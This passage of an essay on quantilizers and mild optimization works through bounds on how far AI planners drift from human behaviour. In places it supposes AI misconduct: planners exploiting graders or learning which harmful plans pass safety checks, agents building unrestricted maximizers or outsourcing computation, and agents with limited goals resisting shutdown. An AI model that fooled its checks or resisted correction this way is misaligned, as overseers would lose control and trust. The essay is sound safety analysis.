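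If the risk halves each round, even after selection, the total stays below twice the first round's risk. With q = 0.1, selection can multiply the probability of a harmful plan by ten, so the checks have to remove 95% of that probability before selection in each round. If they remove only half, the bound grows fivefold per round. The earlier systems would also estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could undermine every later round.

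### The cross-entropy method

Robotics planners like the one described earlier already select in stages. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a common technique in which the planner, in each round, fits a new bell curve, or Gaussian, to the top-scoring plans drawn from the previous one. It usually returns the mean of the final Gaussian.

If the planner kept the exact distribution of its top scorers, k rounds of keeping the top 10% would make no plan more than 10^k times as probable as it was originally. Fitting a Gaussian to the top scorers removes this limit, because the Gaussian also assigns probability to plans that weren't among them.

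Suppose a plan is described by one number x, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting distribution, and the score increases with x. The top 10% have an average x of about 1.755. Consider a planner that moves its Gaussian to this new mean but keeps the standard deviation at 1 so that it can continue exploring. The density ratio between the new and old distributions is

e^(1.755x − 1.54).

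This is about 41 at x = 3, 8,000 at x = 6 and 9 million at x = 10. It has no maximum, so M is infinite after a single round.

If all plans with x above 6 are disastrous, the starting distribution produces a disastrous plan about once in a billion draws. One round of exact selection raises the rate to one in 100 million, while the shifted Gaussian raises it to about one in 90,000. After four rounds, the rate under exact selection is one in 100,000, while the shifted Gaussian is centered at about 7 and 85% of its plans are disastrous.

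If the planner also fits the standard deviation, as the basic method does, the standard deviation falls by almost 60% each round, because the top 10% of plans are much less spread out than the plans they were chosen from. In this example, disasters beyond 6 become practically impossible only because the planner stops exploring too soon, and its mean never gets past about 3. The density ratio still has no limit as the rounds continue, because the Gaussian narrows toward one plan, whose density keeps growing.

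Zhang and colleagues showed this early narrowing on a curve with eight local optima. The ordinary method settled on a worse one even though its samples had included the best. A mixture of several Gaussians often had the same problem, because the shared ranking pulled most of them toward the same place. Separate searches, each with its own ranking, found the best optimum much more consistently. But the published method keeps only the best search, so it loses the variety that a quantilizer needs.

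Repeated selection can also distort the goal when scores are noisy. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that keeping a top percentage of noisy samples favors plans with a good upper quantile over those with the best expected score. For example, suppose half the samples use a plan that always scores 5, and half use a gamble that scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. If the planner keeps the top 10% of samples, it keeps only the successful gambles, so the next round consists entirely of gambles, although their average score is only 2. The same would happen if the other four-fifths of the gambles ended in disaster, because the planner discards the failures. The paper also proposed a variant that optimizes the expected score.

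### Training on the output of a search

The stages can also span a system's whole training. In expert iteration, a search improves on a network's choices, the network learns to imitate the improved choices, and the next search starts from the better network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is the best-known example. Some of the planners that Zhang and colleagues build on combine a network with the cross-entropy method in the same way.

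If each search makes a plan at most t times as probable as the current network does, and the network copies the search perfectly, then M is at most t^k after k rounds. As before, M has no such limit if the copy is imperfect.

BOND (best-of-n distillation) is one way to train a language model on best-of-n outputs. An iterated version uses a small n and updates the reference model as training proceeds. The best of n plans that are each the best of n is the best of n², so if each round works perfectly, the model after k rounds matches best-of-n^k from the original distribution. Twenty rounds with n = 2 would therefore amount to choosing the best of about a million draws, even though no round compares more than two.

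A moving reference has the same effect on training with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ideal training with a penalty of strength β multiplies a plan's probability by at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1. But after ten such rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference, the limit rises to e^10, the same as for a single round with β = 0.1. The KL divergence from each round's own reference would be small, while the total distance from γ kept growing. Using a running average of past models as the reference slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

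A designer can stop it by anchoring part of the penalty to the original distribution. Suppose a fraction a of the penalty applies to the divergence from γ and the rest to the divergence from the previous model. The ideal model's density ratio relative to γ then never exceeds

e^(1/(aβ)),

however many rounds there are. With a = 0.2 and β = 1, the limit is e^5, or about 148.

If the rewards never change, the anchored process ends at the same result as a single round with penalty aβ, so the stages improve neither safety nor performance. They help only if the scoring improves between rounds. With a = 0.2, each new round reduces the influence of older scores by a fifth, so scores from ten rounds ago have about 11% of the influence of the latest ones. When the reference moves to the latest model instead, an early scoring mistake keeps its full influence until later scores happen to cancel it.

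## Limit the optimization inside the search

An agent makes many choices before the quantilizer randomly draws a plan. It interprets the task, settles on an approach, decides which lines of search to pursue and drops most of what it finds. If any of these earlier steps takes the best option available, the random draw may make little difference. One response is to limit how strongly each step optimizes, so that the planner stays close to ordinary plans throughout the search.

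*Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with an AI asked to paint one car pink. It should paint the car and stop, without going on to make sure of the twentieth decimal place. The article points out that at many steps of thought, taking the top-ranked option would be just as easy as taking a random good one. This point is about satisficers, but it also applies to a quantilizer that gets its plans from a planner. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, describes the same open problem in nearly the same words, and adds that a mild agent must not approve of building subagents that optimize harder than it does.

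A single maximizing step can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose an agent reaches its plan in four steps, each a random choice from the top 10% of what a person might do at that point. Each step can multiply the probability of disaster by up to 10, so all four can multiply it by up to 10,000. If human plans end in disaster one time in a million, the agent's plans do so at most 1% of the time. But if one of the four steps instead takes the best of a million options, the multiplier can reach a billion. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, even though the other three steps are unchanged.

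The maximizing step can arise without the designers putting it there. *Embedded Agency* notes that a search through a rich enough space of solutions may return one that is itself an optimizer. An agent with a large goal might also set up a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and the subsystem might propose plans that look like ordinary business but wreck everything else to make more. *Mild optimization* proposes counting the power of any such optimizer against the agent's own limit, which would lead the agent to reject the optimizer as optimizing too hard.

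That requires a way to count optimization, and a count in bits depends on the starting distribution. *Optimization*, an essay on what the word means, notes that almost no random arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms is a car. Building one therefore takes an enormous number of bits relative to random arrangements, but almost none relative to what workers at a car factory do on a normal day. Counting relative to human actions also resolves the concern in *Mild optimization* that even installing a thermostat adds optimization to the world. People install thermostats all the time, so by this measure installing one uses very little of an agent's limit.

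### Caps on candidates, depth and rounds

Engineers already limit optimization in rough ways. Taylor and colleagues mention that game designers restrict how many moves ahead the computer player looks so that people can enjoy the game, and that developers use early stopping, which ends a network's training before it overfits. They call early stopping ad hoc, and in 2016 they knew of no attempt to penalize excessive optimization directly, since it wasn't clear how to measure it. They suggested comparing methods on versions of Atari games with exploitable glitches, to see which agents score well without using the glitches.

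For a quantilizer, a cap is most useful if we can derive M from it. A cap on candidates allows this, because the limit for best-of-n holds however the planner chooses among its n draws from γ. The planner can even take the best candidate, so maximizing over a short list of human plans is compatible with the guarantee. Strictly speaking, then, some steps don't have to be mild, as long as the designers can count the options at those steps.

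Depth works in a similar way. Suppose the planner builds plans as a tree, drawing b continuations at each step from what a person would do next, for d steps. The tree contains at most bᵈ complete plans, and M is at most bᵈ. With a 0.1-quantilizer making the final choice and a human disaster rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Continuations per step (b) | Steps (d) | Limit on M | Limit on the probability of disaster |
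|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | vacuous |

These are small trees by the standards of most planners, so a cap that keeps the guarantee may cost a great deal of performance.

A cap on rounds needs slightly more care because later drafts depend on earlier ones. If the planner keeps the best of three human-style revisions in each of ten rounds, a final draft can be up to 59,049 (3^10) times as probable as it would be if a person made ten revisions. The designers then have to trust people who revise ten times, which seems to ask only slightly more than trusting people who write one draft.

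Limiting a planner's computing time does not establish how selective it is, because a planner that uses the structure of its problem can be very selective in very little time. To find a particular name in an alphabetical list of a billion, a program needs about 30 comparisons, whereas drawing names at random would take about a billion tries. A lookup table can find the name in roughly one step.

### Optimization stored in the weights

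All these limits on M assume that the candidates come from a trusted source. A chess program that looks one move ahead may compare only about 30 legal moves, but if it picks one that no human would play, M is infinite.

Trained planners have the same problem, but it is harder to see because the search happened during training and its result is stored in the network's weights. Twenty rounds of training on the better of two outputs can produce a network whose plans each match the best of about a million draws from γ. If a planner then takes ten plans from this network and keeps the best, only ten candidates count toward the cap, but M may be around ten million. Even with a cap of one candidate, M could be a million.

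An agent may therefore behave like an optimizer without doing any search when it acts. In one toy environment with chests and keys, a small network learns to head for the nearest key. It has no explicit search, but it behaves the same as an agent that maximizes keys.

So the count has to include training. A developer who started from a good imitator of humans and recorded every round of selection could add the bits from training and search, 20 and 3.3 in this example. The total is a limit only if the network's copying was exact. A cap that covers only the search also gives developers a reason to move the optimization into training. If a shallower search makes the agent perform worse, they can train its network on the results of a deeper one and recover much of the lost performance without breaking the cap.

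Caps are also easy to relax. In a discussion of Gillen's work on quantilizers, one participant worried that people would always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more, since each increase would do little harm until one crossed a threshold. Gillen thought people might be less inclined to adjust q if they derived it from a measured limit on the proxy's error instead of picking it by hand.

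### Weighting plans by their impact

Another way to keep a planner mild is to replace the human base distribution with one that favors plans with small effects. A forum participant suggested giving each action a probability that depends on its impact penalty. One candidate penalty is attainable utility, which penalizes an action for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent would then quantilize over this distribution without needing a complicated model of humans.

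Another participant asked what this would add to ordinary training on the utility function with an impact penalty. The answer was that the agent would be "mild on the inside of the algorithm" as well as in its effects, which might prevent problems with inner optimizers. The person who suggested the idea had not thought much further about how such an agent would behave.

A good reason to prefer quantilizing to maximizing with an impact penalty is that a maximizer looks for any plan whose impact the measure underrates. *Mild optimization* warns that driving measured impact as low as possible would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. A quantilizer can make an underrated plan at most 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution.

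But nobody has shown that the base distribution would be safe, and a distribution defined by a formula lacks the track record that human actions have. Its safety depends heavily on how many strange plans there are. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary plans with a penalty of 1 and a billion strange ones with a penalty of 10, and each plan's weight is e raised to minus its penalty. Each ordinary plan gets about 8,000 times as much weight as a strange one, yet the strange plans make up 99% of the distribution. Doubling the strength of the penalty reduces their share to 1.5%, which is still enough to fill the top 1% if they score well.

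The impact measure also has to capture the right effects. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must build a house with as little impact as possible. Living in the house would change the owner's life, which counts as impact, so the system might score better by building the house and keeping the owner out. A base distribution weighted by this measure would favor the same plan.

Whether the agent optimizes mildly internally depends on how it draws its samples, which the suggestion does not specify. If low-impact plans are rare among all possible plans, the agent needs a search to find them, and that search could be as strong as the planner it was supposed to replace.

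### Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

Limits on a planner do little if the agent can build or call another planner that has none. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or change its own code, it will only build successors that think the same way in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable because it builds only agents with the same goal. A satisficer is not, because building a maximizer may also meet its threshold.

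*Mild optimization* holds that a quantilizer does better than a satisficer because it is less likely to rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer. Let B be the set of plans that build or call a dangerous maximizer. Because density ratios are capped, a quantilizer over γ chooses a plan in B with probability at most γ(B)/q. If people would choose such a plan once in ten million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. This is reassuring for one decision, but less so for an agent that makes a new plan every day, because it only has to choose a plan in B once. Over ten years, the upper bound on the probability that it does so rises to about 3.6%.

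*Embedded Agency* doubts that quantilizers are stable, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. This doubt is compatible with the cap, which keeps plans that abandon the method rare if they are rare in the base distribution. But suppose that 1% of human plans for some project would build a quantilizing assistant and another 1% a maximizing one. If the plans with the maximizing assistant score best, a 0.01-quantilizer always chooses one of them.

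A human base distribution may not keep these plans rare either, because people constantly hand problems to optimizers such as route planners and scheduling software. This has seldom done any harm with the optimizers people have had so far. But "give this to the best planner available" could remain an equally common plan while the best planner becomes far more powerful, so the designers would have to judge the human distribution by the tools the agent will have.

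When a planner's proposals are the base distribution, the limit becomes π(B)/q, which is likely to be much weaker. The planner searches for high-scoring plans, and delegating to a stronger optimizer is often an effective way to get a high score. If one proposal in a hundred delegates and those proposals rank highest, a 0.01-quantilizer delegates every time.

Alex Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023) addresses the more basic objection that a capable agent has a reason to stop choosing at random. Judged by the proxy alone, picking randomly from a set of plans can never beat taking the best plan in the set. If the top 10% of plans score 8 on average and the best one scores 10, a quantilizing agent would gain 2 points on average by rewriting itself to take the best plan.

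Appel's answer is to give the agent an infrafunction instead of a single utility function. An infrafunction can be described as a set of possible utility functions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. One suitable set, taken from Taylor's worst-case account, contains every utility function whose average distance from the proxy under γ is at most k. When k is 0.1, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 7, as before. If the best plan has a probability of one in a million under γ, always taking it guarantees 10 − 100,000 = −99,990, so the agent gains nothing by its own standard from switching from quantilizing to always taking that plan.

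Appel also proved that this remains true as the agent learns. The agent can update the infrafunction after each observation so that, judged from the start, pursuing the updated version is at least as good as switching to any other objective. The update depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. If it would have done well according to one possible utility function in those other cases, it can focus less on that function now.

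The result covers infrafunctions in general, including some that don't make an agent mild. If the designers limit the average squared error instead of the average absolute error, the agent favors plans in proportion to how far they exceed a threshold. If they limit only the largest error, the agent takes the best plan that γ allows. Both agents are as stable as the quantilizer, so stability alone is not evidence of safety.

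A commenter on Appel's post argued that most of the difficulty lies in establishing the assumed limit on the proxy's error. If the average error under γ is small, plans that build harmful optimizers must already be rare, and an ordinary quantilizer will seldom choose them. But if one human plan in a million builds a maximizer that causes a loss of a million, those plans alone add 1 to k, and the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee falls from 7 to at most −2. The commenter also doubted that Appel had proved the relevant kind of stability, since an agent can keep its objective and still carry out a plan that gets around its own randomization.

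The commenter expected that most of the top-ranked plans in any simple base distribution would create optimizers. The proposed remedy was to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and assume much worse outcomes beyond them. But if these boundaries apply to the state of the world, the agent also has a reason to stop people from crossing them.

Gillen also accepts that a quantilizer might create a maximizer, and would try using attainable utility to penalize plans that gain much more power than expected of a quantilizer. The penalty would have to cover ways of gaining power that the designers hadn't anticipated, including running a search on someone else's computers. Taylor and colleagues note that mild optimization would be much easier if designers could build systems that don't modify themselves or outsource computation. Designers could then adjust a system's capabilities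 until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire the resources to go further.

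## Rely on safety criteria instead of a base distribution

Most approaches so far try to keep the agent close to a distribution that people already trust. Another view is that this stops working once a capable planner supplies the plans, because if some share of those plans is harmful, a random draw will pick a harmful one at the same rate. On this view, safety has to come from which plans the planner proposes and how the agent judges them.

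Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several colleagues have designed agents along these lines. In a forum discussion, a member of the project raised two objections to drawing uniformly from every policy that clears a threshold. There may be far too many policies to rank, and unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. Both objections are weak against a quantilizer over human actions, but the second applies to a planner's proposals because there is no track record showing that harm is rare among them. The project member would instead use explicit safety criteria to pick among the acceptable plans.

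### A target instead of a maximum

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) sets out the project's premises. An agent should never maximize a function of the state of the world, because people may not be able to agree on a safe one or write it down. Designers should write the decision rule by hand rather than let it emerge from training, which excludes agents that consist of a single large network. Another premise is that some useful measures of safety, such as how much an action changes its surroundings, depend very little on particular human values.

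The user gives the agent an aspiration, which in the simplest case is a target for the expected total of some quantity. More of the quantity is not necessarily better. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) describes a robot butler that has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

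For each option, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that would still be possible. It then moves its target to the nearest value in that range:

| Option | Possible expected totals | Target if the agent takes this option |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Next, the agent picks one option with a target of at most 2.5 and one with a target of at least 2.5, and randomizes between them so that the average is 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

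If the robot picks the bus, it doesn't need to randomize yet, because the bus allows 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it arrives two-thirds of the time, the average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

The same steps work for longer tasks. If the agent's world model is correct and the original target is achievable, the expected total equals the target. If the user specifies a range instead, the expected total falls inside it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

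An agent can meet its target and still be unsafe. The butler could also average 2.5 apples by maximizing 5/12 of the time and minimizing otherwise. An agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The theorem allows any suitable pair of options, so safety depends on how the agent picks them.

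A commenter objected that limited goals can still lead to conflict, since an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The project member agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said that aspirations may be one necessary ingredient of safety. The system would also have to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps by submitting its plans to a human jury.

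### Choosing the safety criteria

Simple safety criteria can lead to the extreme actions they are meant to discourage. Heitzig's team tested two such penalties on a robot that needs fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The first penalty keeps the target near the middle of what is still achievable, and an agent that minimizes it harvests six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rests. The second penalizes large daily changes, and an agent that minimizes it does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and harvests six on each of the last two. An agent that minimizes the sum of the penalties still harvests six on the first day. The team attributed these results to evaluating each penalty only one step ahead.

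Dima and colleagues suggest criteria that account for effects further ahead. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, either deliberately or by malfunctioning. An agent that can bring about any one of 1,024 futures has a disordering potential of 10 bits, while an agent with only two possible futures has 1 bit. Keeping this number low keeps the agent out of positions where a failure could have large effects. Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people. This brings back the human distribution as a preference, but Dima and colleagues measure closeness by KL divergence, which does little to keep rare events rare.

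They also advise having the agent choose each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where a larger β means stronger selection, rather than minimizing these penalties outright. This limits how much a bounded error in a penalty can affect the choice. With β = 5, setting one action's penalty too low by 1 makes that action at most about 148 times as probable, whereas a strict minimizer might switch to it completely. But the formula doesn't protect against a kind of harm that the criteria ignore altogether.

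Heitzig's later work replaces the list of criteria with a single measure of human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals the person could attain, whatever the person actually wants. In their preferred version, it is

log₂ Σ C²,

where C is the discounted probability of attaining each possible goal. Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the figure falls to 1 bit. The agent combines these figures across people, giving more weight to those with less power, and favors actions that raise the long-term result without always taking the best one.

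Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, which could conflict with accepting correction. And the agent is again pursuing a high value of a function of the world, though only softly, so getting that function right matters more.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

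Any safety criterion is a grader, meaning a rule that scores plans. Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that an agent aiming to find highly graded plans will look for plans that fool the grader.

They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about what the mother would rate as working hard. At first the children behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to time spent near the gym, so the second child starts spending time there. As that child becomes much more intelligent, it finds stranger plans that get enormous ratings and have nothing to do with school.

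Part of the problem is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which choosing the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select an overestimate. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, the best of 1,000 by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. A designer could probably tolerate errors that grow this slowly.

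Turner and Baker worry about much larger errors. They imagine a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible plans would impair the panel members studying them and make them report a huge number. Turner and Baker expect the same problem with graders for planting flowers or petting dogs, so they don't think it comes from the complexity of human values.

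If they are right, designers need to care about what the planner proposes, but can't rely on a grader to catch every bad proposal from a planner that optimizes for high grades. Turner's remedy is an agent that values diamonds themselves. He points out that a person planning a trip to the store considers perhaps three plans, and that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. An agent that understood its own weaknesses would similarly avoid lines of thought likely to fool it.

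Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that planning is too useful to give up, so researchers will have to make it safe. Another noted that people fall for cults and crazy ideologies even though they consider few plans, and that a very capable AI might have to search as much as a whole society does. The commenter added that charitable funders deal with misleading proposals by making their evaluations harder to fool. Turner answered that funders have to do this because misleading applicants exist, but a designer starting from scratch shouldn't build one into the system. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a designer whose planner has already learned to seek high scores.

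Turner and Baker also asked what a quantilizer's base distribution would be, where to put the threshold, and whether any threshold would leave mostly plans that actually produce diamonds. They doubted that any would if the base were uniform over plans. Gillen replied that the base should be an imitator of humans, or at least a distribution whose outcomes people can evaluate. Gillen would derive the threshold from a limit on the proxy's average error, as in Taylor's worst-case account, and argued that a suitable threshold exists if that limit is good enough. In Gillen's version, the best policy sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain. Gillen conceded that a uniform base would make it hard to get a useful limit and would require a great deal of optimization.

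These are good answers for a human base distribution. For a planner, the designers could evaluate a random sample of its proposals, but ruling out rare harm takes a large sample. If they find no disasters among 300 proposals, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A 0.01-quantilizer could multiply that rate by 100, making disaster certain. The designers would need about 30,000 proposals with no disasters to limit the quantilizer's disaster rate to 1%, and they would have to be able to recognize a disastrous proposal.

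### What a check on plans achieves

A good check can still remove a lot of harm. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals are harmful, and that a check removes 99% of the harmful ones and none of the others. On average, 0.3 harmful proposals and 70 harmless ones pass, so the harmful share is

0.3 / 70.3 = 0.43%.

Picking at random from the original proposals would have left it at 30%. The figure stays at 0.43% even if the agent keeps drawing until something passes, as long as each draw is independent and comes from the same distribution. It changes a good deal under other conditions:

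| Situation | Harmful share of the agent's choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice among plans that pass | 0.43% |
| The check also rejects half of the harmless plans | 0.85% |
| 0.1-quantilizer, with the missed plans ranked highest | 4.3% |
| Random choice, but half of the harmful proposals are of a kind the check misses | 17.8% |
| 0.01-quantilizer, with the missed plans ranked highest | 43% |
| Always the top-ranked plan, with the missed plans ranked highest | 100% |

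The ranking may well favor the plans that the check misses, because plans with hidden harm can raise the score in ways that other plans can't. As the 17.8% row illustrates, if training rewards the planner for passing the check, the planner can learn which harmful plans pass without proposing more harmful plans than before. If all its harmful plans were ones that pass, the check would remove none of them and the harmful share would return to 30%.

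*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about helper models that train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if its training reward depends on the helper's output than if its objective is largely independent of that output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities and computing resources. Designers should therefore keep at least one check out of the planner's training, and measure that check's error rate on the planner's current proposals rather than on old ones.

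If a second check also caught 99% of harmful plans, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the harmful share would fall from 0.43% to about 0.004%. If both checks missed the same plans, the share would not change.

### Harms that nobody names

For harms that designers can describe, explicit criteria can give a stronger guarantee than a quantilizer. With Dima and colleagues' method, a user can require at least a 95% chance of finishing a task and at most a 0.1% chance of a particular accident. If both requirements can be met together and the world model is right, the agent meets them however unusual its plan is. This guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's factor M. But a search can also exploit errors in the world model, because a plan may look safe only where the model is wrong.

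The approach gives up a bound that holds for every unknown cost function. Suppose that walking to the apple market damages a farmer's crop and nobody has told the butler. People making the same trip walk once in 1,000 times. The butler that walks with probability 5/6 meets its target exactly, but it damages the crop about 833 times as often as people do. A 0.1-quantilizer over human shopping trips would damage it at most 10 times as often as people do, even if its designers didn't know about the damage.

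## How far do planners' proposals lie from human ones?

The human-based bound is M/q times the expected harm of human plans, so it is useful only if M is small. If one in a million human plans causes a disaster and q is 0.1, M can be at most 1,000 to keep the bound on the probability of disaster within 1%. A game-playing program seems to have exceeded 1,000 with a single move. For language models, M is astronomically large when comparing exact texts, but it may be below 100 for some of the plans that the texts express. Most of these measurements compare a trained model with an earlier version of itself, not with people.

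### A one-in-10,000 move

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at Go by four games to one. Commentators first thought its move 37 in the second game was a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

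Google DeepMind's history page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to AlphaGo, explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo itself calculated the figure by estimating what a human player would do.

If a quantilizer over human moves ranks move 37 first, it plays the move 1% of the time with q = 0.01, half the time with q = 0.0002, and every time with q = 0.0001. If AlphaGo's search would nearly always have chosen move 37, the move's density ratio relative to human play was about 10,000.

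This is a single move, famous because it was strange. But a player makes many moves in a game, and the ratios multiply. If 100 of AlphaGo's moves were on average twice as probable as under human play, the whole sequence would be about 10^30 times as probable.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also an imitator's estimate, and imitators are least reliable for rare actions. Fan Hui thought that no experienced player would have played move 37. But Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which Google DeepMind also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance. A base distribution of the moves Lee himself makes after long thought might have made move 78 much more probable. M therefore depends on which people supply the base distribution and how long they have to think.

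AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, so nothing in its training kept it near human play. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero found new strategies even in chess, which people had already analyzed heavily with computers.

### Whether training finds new solutions

Language models' proposals might stay closer to human ones because the models start by learning to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces new solutions or only raises the probability of ones the model could already produce.

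They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k also gives some information about M. If the base model (the model before this training) solves a problem with probability p, training can make a correct answer at most 1/p times as probable. For a problem that the base model solves once in 200 attempts, the density ratio for "a correct answer" is at most 200.

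Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of contest problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved.

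Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers, though they checked only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. If so, M for correct answers is probably in the tens or hundreds on these problems, which is small enough to give a useful bound relative to the base model.

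In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall scores hide some real gains. They followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

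Chen and colleagues then focused the training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. On a 2025 contest, the trained model solved 63.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for the base model. On the other three benchmarks, the two models performed about the same. These experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

After 256 failures, the true chance of success could still be about 1.2% per attempt, so a solution may have been within reach. The density ratio would then be at most about 85, but it would have no limit if the chance were zero.

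*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a training method that preserves rare correct solutions, but only those the base model already has. It argues that developers still need something else to add new ones, such as search, tools or distillation (training on a stronger model's output). This is only partly reassuring, because capable planners often use search and tools.

Both sides may be partly right, because better execution of familiar steps can let a model reach solutions that were practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution has 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95%, that becomes about once in 13. Making each correct step 1.19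 times as probable therefore makes the whole solution about 5,400 times as probable.

Results on agents fit this account. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for single answers. Yet when both models chose their next action from the same position, the trained model's choice was better less than half the time. Its advantage came mainly from recovering after errors and keeping long tasks on course. We should therefore expect M to be larger for planners that carry out long tasks than for models that answer one question.

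### Small differences over many tokens

Zhu and colleagues also measured the density ratio for whole runs on a set of tasks in a computer terminal. The trained model's individual actions were fairly typical of the base model. Their negative log probability under the base model averaged 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the base model's own actions. But over a successful run, including all the reasoning, the log density ratio totaled about 228, so the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely as the base model to produce that exact text.

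Such numbers are normal for long texts. The KL divergence between two models over a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If that average is 0.01 nats and a text has 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 nats. The largest density ratio is never smaller than e raised to the KL divergence, so M is at least e^100, or about 3 × 10^43.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. They found a much lower KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to copy a stronger model's solutions. But even a low divergence adds up quickly if it recurs at every token:

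| Average divergence per token (nats) | Total over 1,000 tokens | Total over 10,000 tokens | Smallest possible M over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^434 |

The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning seems to be general. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning settles on solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, because it learns from the model's own samples. Supervised fine-tuning can move a model much further, depending on whose answers it copies. A planner trained on the output of a strong search, as in expert iteration, may therefore end up further from its starting point than these reinforcement learning results suggest.

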